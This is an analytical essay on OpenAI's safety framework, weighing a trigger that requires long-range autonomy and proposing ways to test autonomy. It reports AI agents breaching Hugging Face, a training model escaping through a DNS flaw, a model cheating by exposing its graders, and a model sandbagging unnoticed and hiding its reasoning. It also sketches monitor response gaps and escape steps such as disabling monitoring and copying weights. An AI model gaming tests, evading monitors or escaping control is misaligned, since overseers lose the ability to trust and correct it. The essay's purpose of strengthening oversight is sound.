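OpenAI monitors the model in several stages. Simple detectors examine its internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and review its actions across the whole session. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

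This instruction addresses one of the failures before the Hugging Face attack, when responders let the test continue in June. Staff now need a good reason to let a run continue, and uncertainty is not enough. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, a model could still have about an hour to act. A response within an hour would have interrupted the July attack, in which the agents took several hours to spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure, but it might be too slow to stop a model from deleting data or disabling a monitor.

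OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, which is the computing a model uses to produce its output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models, but that overstates the share. If the models use 100 units of inference, the monitors add 20, or about 17% of the new total of 120. The share is smaller in training, because some of the computing goes to updating the model rather than to inference. For example, if a training run used 70 of its 100 units on inference, monitoring would add 14 units.

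The figure is OpenAI's own estimate and excludes engineering work and delays. The company says costs vary substantially between workloads. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, saying that teams could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. These delays may have cost OpenAI more than the monitors did.

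Monitoring uses more compute the more a model is used, so monitoring a brief experiment would take little compute, even though the model might turn out to be harmless. Waiting for demonstrated autonomy is harder to justify for monitoring than for a long pause in training.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in principle. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers cannot yet be as rigorous as those industries.

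A developer would have to make its case in writing before continuing, whether or not anyone had demonstrated autonomy. It could presumably still cite evidence that a model lacks autonomy, as OpenAI can in a Safeguards Report.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include recommendations to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, attack its own sandboxes to find flaws, and automatically pause a run when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach it to disguise its reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

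A written argument needs to be tested, as an incident eight days earlier had shown. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It later introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step of a response, but a person or an automated system must first notice the problem and give the order.

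### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the first Astra model, in October. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests gave OpenAI evidence of how the model tended to behave, and neither a capability-only trigger nor a conjunctive trigger requires such evidence.

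This was a setback after OpenAI's published results for the first Astra. In a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. But the announcement did not say how many tests were run, and a small number could easily miss a model that attacks only occasionally.

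Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is mildly reassuring, since one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are informative even though their estimates of how often a model will misbehave can be wrong.

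The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next. A company that relies on a model's good behaviour to justify lighter safeguards would need to test each new version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 tests now cover attacks on infrastructure outside a model's task and unauthorized requests from other agents, both of which were part of the July attack.

Outside organizations will examine some of this evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would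 detect this. These assessments could help answer the complaint that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what its experts had seen in GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The clause OpenAI promised in February

In February, OpenAI said that later versions of its Preparedness Framework would clarify that misalignment safeguards were required only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. As of early December 2026, the latest version still appeared to be Version 2, from April 2025, so there was no new clause to settle the dispute.

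News reports in August suggested that OpenAI would soon replace its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and eWeek wrote that OpenAI considered it obsolete. OpenAI's own post was more restrained, calling for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement designating Astra as Critical still linked to the 2025 version. In late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training, but did not say whether this would be version 3 or a separate document. Its newsroom page, OpenAI's *Safety*, listed no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. A post on 18 November described OpenAI's safeguards from training to deployment but was not a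 new version of the framework.

If OpenAI now adds the conjunctive clause, it will fit poorly with the company's newer rules. OpenAI would have to monitor any test in which a model as capable as Sol uses tools, but could use a less capable model with High cyber capability throughout the company without misalignment safeguards until someone had evidence of its autonomy. OpenAI could defend this difference if it had good reason to think that less capable models cannot sustain an attack, but it would then need the robust test for autonomy that it lacked in February.

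Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules. For now, OpenAI's monitoring rule is only a company policy announced in a blog post. OpenAI could probably weaken it without having to explain why, unless it writes the rule into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is binding under California's SB 53.

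## How long-range autonomy could be measured and a conjunctive trigger tested

A conjunctive trigger only works if someone can tell whether a model has long-range autonomy. In February 2026, OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on proxies. By September, it had concluded that its framework required safeguards for internal use of a newer model, Astra, given the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). That passage does not name a test that had shown this ability.

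### The parts of the definition

The table splits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy into parts that a tester could examine. It adds recovery from error because long attacks rarely go to plan, and a model that cannot recover will eventually need help.

| Part of the definition | Closest existing measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the operation | METR's time horizon | Opponents, and the messiness of real work |
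| Absence of direction | Cyber ranges in which the model receives only a goal | Whether a simple script could replace the help that people gave |
| Recovery from error | CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks | How often a model recovers, since Irregular publishes only overall success rates |
| Social engineering | None of OpenAI's three cyber benchmarks for GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the model could trick an employee into giving it access |
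| Sufficiency for severe harm | Expert judgement about what a successful test implies | Direct evidence, which nobody could safely collect |

Social engineering may matter less for a misaligned model than for a criminal, because the model is already inside the company's network. But the model might still need to persuade an engineer to approve a request or hand over a password. A test could include simulated employees, played by other models or by consenting staff.

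Severe harm is harder to test for, because no simulation can show that a model would cause damage on the scale OpenAI has in mind. But testers can simulate an earlier stage of the harm that misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent, in which the model escapes the company's control. In a replica of the company's research network, they could test whether the model can disable the monitoring, gain administrator access and copy dummy weights to an outside server. A model that did all of this would have overcome many of the obstacles to causing a catastrophe.

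### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

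The curve is roughly p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The decline can be slow, so a model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The relevant rate depends on the threat, since a model that must avoid detection needs to be reliable, while one that can retry freely may need to succeed only once.

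METR stresses that a 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can also run for days on work that METR would not call long. For example, METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, or a search of a huge text for a few hidden items, as one long task, because the work could be split among many workers. This weakens one piece of evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, which is that it spent tens of hours looking for software bugs in the US government's tests. Much of a bug search can be divided in this way, while an intrusion is harder to divide because each step depends on what the intruder found before.

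METR's tasks are also tidier than an attack, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success that a computer can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. A time horizon could therefore overstate how well a model would manage an intrusion. METR's human workers are also new to each task and probably take longer than an expert who knows the system. This would make the tasks look longer and so lengthen the model's time horizon, which matters if a company wants to state its threshold in hours.

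METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, because the suite has too few long tasks to show where the best models start to fail. The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter horizons. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. A company that wrote "a 20-hour time horizon" into its framework would have to name the version of the suite, or a revision could move a model across the threshold.

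### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem became severe in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later ran about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three ways.

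| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work.

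If a company had set its threshold for long-range autonomy at 24 hours, Sol would have fallen well short of it under METR's usual method and easily exceeded it under the other two. If the company chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, it could decide whether its own safeguards applied.

METR has good reason to count cheating as failure. It wants to know whether a model can do the work, and a model that steals the answer to a 30-hour task has not shown that it can sustain 30 hours of effort. But stealing the answer is a worrying sign of misalignment, because it involves finding a weakness in the surrounding system and using it without permission, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anyone testing a conjunctive trigger should therefore report cheating separately, and not treat it as evidence that the model can or can't complete a long operation.

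### The 32-step cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a task much closer to OpenAI's example of a cyberattack. Its cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. They include stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking programs apart to find their weaknesses. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

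Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

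Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good versions could easily score 3 and 6 by chance. GPT-5.5 also has two published results on this range, 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post. AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved. The earlier version could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

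GPT-5.3-Codex never finished "The Last Ones". This modestly supports OpenAI's view that it lacked long-range autonomy, but AISI gave it only five attempts with the largest computing budget. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail all five about 5% of the time.

Nobody defends the networks in AISI's ranges, no security software interferes, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Defenders matter for autonomy because a model's first mistake may end the attack, whereas on AISI's ranges it can recover by trying something else. The ranges also don't test how an intruder gets into the network, which often involves tricking an employee.

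A misaligned model in an AI company could face either a defended network or an undefended one. The company's network should be much better guarded than AISI's range, yet in June and July 2026 OpenAI's agents controlled an internal server for days before anyone rebuilt it. An undefended range may fairly represent a company whose monitors are switched off, and misalignment safeguards are supposed to correct that condition.

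AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that when a model stalls on the range, the result does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A company applying a conjunctive trigger needs to know which it was. A model that lacked the skill may not belong in the High category at all, while one that had the skill but could not sustain a long plan would be covered only by a capability-only trigger.

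### Newer tests and a saturated yardstick

Irregular's account of GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest to separating the two abilities. OpenAI had reported only that the model solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* adds that the model often found plausible ways in or recognized the right kind of weakness, but could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. It did well on bounded tasks. This is the strongest published support for OpenAI's judgement in February, because Irregular saw the model show some of the skills an attack needs but fail to sustain one.

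Newer models have completed scenarios on the same benchmark, CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra, which solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench as its test for autonomy and set the threshold at completing any one scenario, both of these models would have met it and GPT-5.3-Codex would not. A stricter threshold could still have excluded Astra, because Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

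Other tests are becoming too easy. AISI calculates time horizons for a separate set of short, self-contained hacking tasks at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest of these tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time despite the limit. Without the limit, AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon for the best models because they succeed too often. The 32-step range may soon become too easy as well, since The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

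A test that every leading model passes can still show that a model is autonomous, but it no longer distinguishes a model that can barely complete an attack from one that could sustain a campaign for weeks. For a trigger, misreading a failure is more dangerous. A model that fails a range may be close to passing, or may pass with better software, and a few failed runs will not show which.

### Designing a test for both conditions

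A company could build a usable test from these parts, but it would need to set the rules before seeing any results, test hacking and autonomy together, and account for models that do not show their full ability.

#### Thresholds fixed in advance

OpenAI already sets warning scores in advance for cybersecurity and could do the same for long-range autonomy. The rules would have to specify the scenarios, the number of runs, the computing budget, how to score cheating, and which kinds of human help count.

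Suppose the company uses six attack scenarios and runs each ten times. If the model completes an attack without substantive help in any of the 60 runs, and a reviewer confirms that it did not depend on a flaw in the test, the company treats autonomy as demonstrated. One success is a low bar, but OpenAI already counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass on its own cyber range. If the model fails all 60 runs, the company can rule out an average success rate above about 5% on those scenarios (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), provided it has good reason to think the model performed as well as it could. Without such a reason, the company treats the result as unresolved and applies the safeguards as though the model were autonomous.

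Testing several scenarios matters because models tend to fail some tasks every time and pass others every time. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and never solved another third. Running one scenario 60 times could therefore show conclusively that a model cannot complete it, but reveal little about whether the model can complete a different one.

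Sixty runs would be affordable at roughly $5,100, since a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Teams of agents would use far more computing, and building realistic scenarios would probably cost more still. Testing also takes time, and the one to two weeks METR needs at minimum for a time horizon evaluation is long for a company that constantly updates its models.

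#### Skill and autonomy in the same task

If the company tests hacking and autonomy on separate tasks, it may learn that a model can exploit software and can finish long coding jobs, but it won't learn whether the model can sustain an attack. Terminal-Bench, the proxy OpenAI named in February, had this weakness.

Testing both in one task brings back AISI's problem that a stalled run has two possible explanations. The tester can separate them by running the same attack under different conditions:

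- **Alone:** a script approves every action and restarts the model if it stops, but never gives advice.
- **With an expert:** a person corrects the model's mistakes and suggests what to do next.
- **One step at a time:** the tester sets up each stage of the attack separately and sees whether the model can do it.

A model that can do the separate steps, and can finish the whole task with an expert's help but not alone, has the skill but lacks the autonomy. If it cannot do the steps, it lacks the skill. The script counts as part of the model's equipment because any company's ordinary software could do the same job.

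Success rates on the separate steps also provide a baseline for the whole attack. Suppose a model completes each of 32 steps 98% of the time when the tester sets it up separately. If the model did as well during a complete attack, and every step had to work the first time, it would finish about 52% of runs (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). If it finishes only 10%, something about the length of the attack is causing failures, such as lost information or an early mistake that surfaces later. If it finishes 80%, it is recovering from mistakes, which is one of the abilities the test should detect.

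#### The strongest tools and teams of agents

When OpenAI tests models in tracked categories, it uses versions that rarely refuse and runs them with the best available software and the highest settings. An autonomy test needs the same setup and a large computing budget, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

The test should also include teams of agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents kept one another's notes and carried on when individual agents stopped. Testing them one at a time could have missed this. A company that runs thousands of agents at once should measure what a group that size can do with a shared message board, and should count help from other copies of the model as the model's own work.

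Such a test is itself dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, so the company should run this one with misalignment safeguards in place, even though the test is meant to determine whether they are needed.

#### Models that recognize tests or hold back

A model that realizes it is being tested may deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. It also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. A failed test with nothing suspicious in the reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, although these results do not show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

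OpenAI's framework allows the company to respond to underperformance either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. To overcome underperformance, a tester could train the model on similar attacks, or hide stages it has already solved elsewhere among the new ones and treat failure on them as a warning sign. For an upper bound, the company could use the model's best performance on any comparable long task, including ordinary engineering work. If a model routinely finishes coding jobs that take days but stops every attack after an hour, the company should not rely on the attack results.

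#### Outside review

The company benefits from a finding that its model is not autonomous, so someone else should check that finding. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of tracked categories when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and when such evaluation is available and feasible. The provision does not cover long-range autonomy, which is only a research category.

As an outside reviewer of Sol, METR received versions of the model without some of its usual restrictions and could read its raw reasoning. But METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For a trigger with legal consequences, reviewers should see the thresholds before the test and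 the full records afterwards, and should be free to publish whether the model passed.

#### Retesting after upgrades

The two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions with the same name. AISI concluded that large gains do not always require a new release. OpenAI already reapplies its framework when a significant change in deployment makes a report out of date. An autonomy test should also be due when a model gets better memory or note-keeping software, a much larger computing budget, or a new ability for agents to communicate. Each of these could keep a model from stalling, even with its weights unchanged.

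### What imperfect tests do to each trigger

Even a well-designed test will sometimes give wrong results, and a conjunctive trigger combines the errors of two tests. Nobody has measured either test's error rate, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose the cyber test identifies 90% of the models that have High capability, and the autonomy test identifies 70% of those that have long-range autonomy. A capability-only trigger would then apply safeguards to 90% of the models that have both abilities. A conjunctive trigger would apply them only when both tests identify the model. If the tests' errors are independent, it would cover 63% of those models (0.9 × 0.7).

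The two tests' mistakes may not be independent. If the autonomy test misses every model that the cyber test misses, the conjunctive trigger catches 70%, which is the most it can catch. If the tests never miss the same model, it catches 60%, because the 10% missed by the cyber test and the 30% missed by the autonomy test add up. Testing both abilities in the same task would probably make the misses overlap and bring the figure closer to 70%, since a model that holds back or struggles with the software would do badly on both.

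In return, the conjunctive trigger applies misalignment safeguards to fewer models that lack long-range autonomy. Suppose the autonomy test wrongly flags 10% of these models. Among those with High cyber capability, the capability-only trigger applies the safeguards to 90%, while the conjunctive trigger applies them to 9% (0.9 × 0.1), again assuming the two tests' errors are independent.

| | Capability-only trigger | Conjunctive trigger |
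|---|---|---|
| High cyber models with long-range autonomy that get safeguards | 90% | 63% (60–70% if mistakes are related) |
| High cyber models without it that get safeguards | 90% | 9% (0–10% if mistakes are related) |

In this comparison, safeguards count as unneeded if the model lacks long-range autonomy. Critics of the conjunctive trigger would dispute that, because a skilled model might do harm in a few steps.

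The totals depend on how common autonomy is. If 40 of 100 models with High cyber capability are autonomous, the capability-only trigger misses 4 of them and applies unneeded safeguards to 54 of the other 60. The conjunctive trigger misses about 15 and applies unneeded safeguards to about 5, so it spares roughly 49 models but misses 11 more. If 80 of the 100 are autonomous, it spares only about 16 and misses about 22 more. The conjunctive trigger therefore becomes a worse tradeoff as models improve and more of them become autonomous, even if the tests stay equally accurate.

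A company can also shift the balance between missed models and unneeded safeguards by changing its standard of proof. Suppose it presumes that a model is autonomous unless the test rules it out, and the test flags 95% of autonomous models and half of the rest. If the capability and autonomy tests err independently, the conjunctive trigger would cover about 86% of models with both abilities, close to the capability-only trigger's 90%. It would apply unneeded safeguards to 45% of cyber-capable models that lack autonomy, instead of 90%. In this example, most of the conjunctive trigger's danger comes from waiting for a demonstration of autonomy, so a company could remove much of it while keeping the autonomy condition.

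### Checking the error rates afterwards

The company could estimate how often its autonomy test actually misses autonomous models or raises false alarms by comparing the results with what its models later do. The test would have missed a model if the company had found it not to be autonomous, but monitoring records showed that it had completed a long operation, harmful or not, without substantive help. A model that passed the test but kept losing track of long jobs over months of use, even with good software and large budgets, would look like a false alarm.

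Most of this evidence would come from ordinary work, because attacks are rare and an autonomous model may never misbehave. OpenAI already has extensive records of such work. To compare Astra with Sol, it used a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. It could use similar records to measure how long each model worked before a person had to correct it.

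The company would have to monitor models it had judged not to be autonomous as closely as the rest. If it monitored only the models it had judged autonomous, it would rarely discover the ones the test had missed, and the test would look more accurate than it was. Checking a random sample of work from every model with High cyber capability would avoid this without requiring full safeguards for all of them.

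A single company would still have few cases. If it identified ten autonomous models from its records and its test had caught seven of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Companies would get better estimates by pooling their results, perhaps through AISI or its American counterpart, but they would first need to agree on what counts as autonomy.

OpenAI could start with models it already has. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is a known case of agents carrying out an intrusion without human direction, so any proposed autonomy test should flag that model when it is run as a team of agents. A test that didn't would be too weak to use. OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, which it judged on proxies and internal observation. If the test flagged the research model, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed every run with no sign of deliberately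 underperforming, OpenAI would have much better evidence for the judgement it made in February.

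## The arguments for and against requiring autonomy

A better test for autonomy would narrow the dispute over OpenAI's trigger but not end it, because the two sides also disagree about what a company should do while it is unsure. Neither side has set out its reasons in full. OpenAI explained its position in a few paragraphs of a system card, and its critics mostly argued that it had broken its own rules, which doesn't settle whether the rules were wise. Some of the best arguments on each side are therefore reconstructions from facts that OpenAI or its critics have published.

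### Whether severe harm needs an autonomous model

OpenAI argues that a model inside the company would have to act independently for a long time to steal its own weights or sabotage research. Its work on outside attacks also supports requiring autonomy, because it concluded that it could best assess severe cyber risk by looking at whole campaigns rather than single actions. An intruder has to keep its access, hide, and recover from mistakes over days or weeks, and each step risks detection. A model that loses track of its task after an hour would probably be detected or stop.

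This is convincing for damage that the model must do by itself from start to finish, but less so for damage that continues after the model has stopped. A model could spend 20 minutes adding a hidden weakness to the company's monitoring software, and a more autonomous model could exploit it months later. GPT-5.3-Codex performed very well when Apollo Research told it to carry out short sabotage tasks.

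An outsider could also supply the direction that the model lacks. OpenAI's framework lists "subversion by an adversary" as one reason a model might cause severe harm. Someone could hijack an internal model by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and then keep directing it. The model would need no more autonomy than Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. So autonomy makes the worst outcomes more likely, but some of them could happen without it.

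### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI did not mention the burden of safeguards when it explained the autonomy condition in February 2026, but its later experience would support requiring autonomy on those grounds. In August, OpenAI reported that monitoring needed extra computing and that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. Eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, many of the model's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that the disruption had held up that work too. Taking all these measures for a model that stalls after an hour might waste security engineers' time.

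The burden of safeguards in August is a poor guide to what it would have been in February, though. In August, OpenAI was hurriedly rebuilding its research systems after a breach, for a model it suspected had Critical capability. In February, it was already reviewing its staff's use of Codex after the fact and could have built on that. OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards, and wrote in its framework that most deployments may need few new ones. If that is right, most of the burden comes with the first model that needs safeguards, and waiting mainly postpones it.

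Delay could also hurt the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI offers Aardvark, its AI security researcher, free to some open-source projects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models that are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gives defenders a head start, which may shrink as models improve. One could therefore argue that a narrow tool for finding flaws should reach defenders quickly, without safeguards designed for a model that might run its own attack campaign.

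But the safeguards that hinder defenders are mostly those against misuse, which apply under both triggers. OpenAI expected its misuse measures for GPT-5.3-Codex to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and OpenAI admits that they can hinder legitimate users. Safeguards on OpenAI's internal use don't limit what an outside defender may ask a model to do. They could delay a release, but a tool that only reads code and writes reports is fairly easy to confine.

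Another argument for the autonomy condition, again a reconstruction, is that people stop taking a rule seriously if it applies to everything. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. By July, it was giving that rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small, cheap ones. A capability-only trigger could soon cover nearly everything a leading company builds, and staff might start treating a Safeguards Report as paperwork.

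OpenAI warned that false alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers. When it tested its misuse monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, only about 24% of the answers the monitor flagged belonged in the dangerous categories.

However, a rule may apply to many models because many models are dangerous. If every new model is good at hacking, a company needs basic safeguards on all of them. An autonomy condition would not limit the number of covered models for long, since most models would meet it once they could work alone for days. A better way to keep the rule credible would be to apply light measures widely and use expensive ones only rarely.

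### What can go wrong while a company waits

The Midas Project and Zvi Mowshowitz both argued that OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. A condition that nobody can check is hard to apply fairly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, looks for numerical thresholds that match the tests a company runs. In February, OpenAI's autonomy condition had no numerical threshold and no robust test.

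A defender of the condition can answer that hacking is hard to measure too. The same assessment found that most of Anthropic's thresholds had no numbers, and OpenAI accepts that a model could pass all three of its cyber benchmarks and still not have High cyber capability. If poor measurement disqualified a condition, most capability thresholds would have to be dropped. This seems right, but OpenAI treated doubt about hacking as a reason to add safeguards and doubt about autonomy as a reason not to. Weak tests are a better reason to change how OpenAI handles doubt about autonomy than to ignore autonomy.

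Another objection is that autonomy tends to increase with hacking skill, so the condition would exempt few models. In December 2025, OpenAI itself linked its models' growing cyber capabilities to their ability to work alone for longer periods, Axios reported. But a model can still be much better at hacking than at working alone for long periods. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model succeeded in 98% of its attempts at simulated network attacks and 91% at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only about a quarter of its attempts at the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The gap might be even wider for a small model trained only to find bugs.

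When cyber capability and autonomy increase together, a trigger that requires both covers the same models as one that requires only cyber capability, unless the company fails to recognize a model's autonomy. The correlation therefore makes the autonomy requirement less useful, but the requirement does harm only if the company makes that mistake.

A finding that a model lacks autonomy can become false without any change to the model, so a company may not notice. In July, OpenAI's agents overcame their individual limits by sharing notes. In a more ordinary example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol could plan and carry out a long scientific task while keeping a structured record of the work and coordinating other agents. Engineers can add software for this kind of teamwork long before anyone repeats the autonomy tests. Retesting after each upgrade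 would catch changes that staff make, but it could miss those that agents make themselves, as when OpenAI's agents found their own way to communicate.

Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI said its misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took a "months-long" effort. With Astra, OpenAI needed a few days of test results to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability, but weeks to get its systems ready. If a company waits for demonstrated autonomy before it starts building safeguards, it must either stop using the model in the meantime or use it without them.

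One reply is that developers could build the safeguards early and switch them on later. OpenAI's framework commits it to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High in cybersecurity in the near future. Yet when GPT-5.3-Codex arrived less than three months later, OpenAI's internal monitoring was still inadequate for a misalignment report. Preparation is easy to put off when nobody can test the condition for switching safeguards on, because developers then have no deadline.

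Finally, the developer has an interest in the answer. Nathan Calvin's criticism of OpenAI's timing, which Nolan reported, came close to this argument. When the evidence is mixed, people working towards a launch may prefer the interpretation that lets them launch, even if they are acting in good faith.

OpenAI can reply that it also judges its own models' hacking skill, and that it presumed GPT-5.3-Codex to be High even though this was inconvenient. That counts against the suspicion that OpenAI will always choose the easier finding. But OpenAI had set warning scores in advance only for hacking, so it had more room to reach a convenient answer about autonomy.

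### How sure a company needs to be

A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty about autonomy a company should accept before it acts. It needs three quantities:

- **q** is the probability that a model with High cyber capability is also autonomous.
- **D** is the expected harm that the safeguards would avert if the model is autonomous.
- **C** is the cost of the safeguards.

The company pays C whether or not the model turns out to be autonomous. On average, the safeguards avert harm worth q × D, so they are worthwhile when q × D is greater than C, that is, when q > C/D.

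Suppose the burden of the safeguards, C, is 1 and the harm they would avert if the model is autonomous, D, is 20. The break-even probability is then 1/20, or 5%. A company that sees a 10% chance that its model is autonomous should apply the safeguards, even though it thinks the model probably isn't. Waiting until it is 95% sure would be right only if D were no more than about 1.05 times C, which would make the burden nearly as great as the harm averted.

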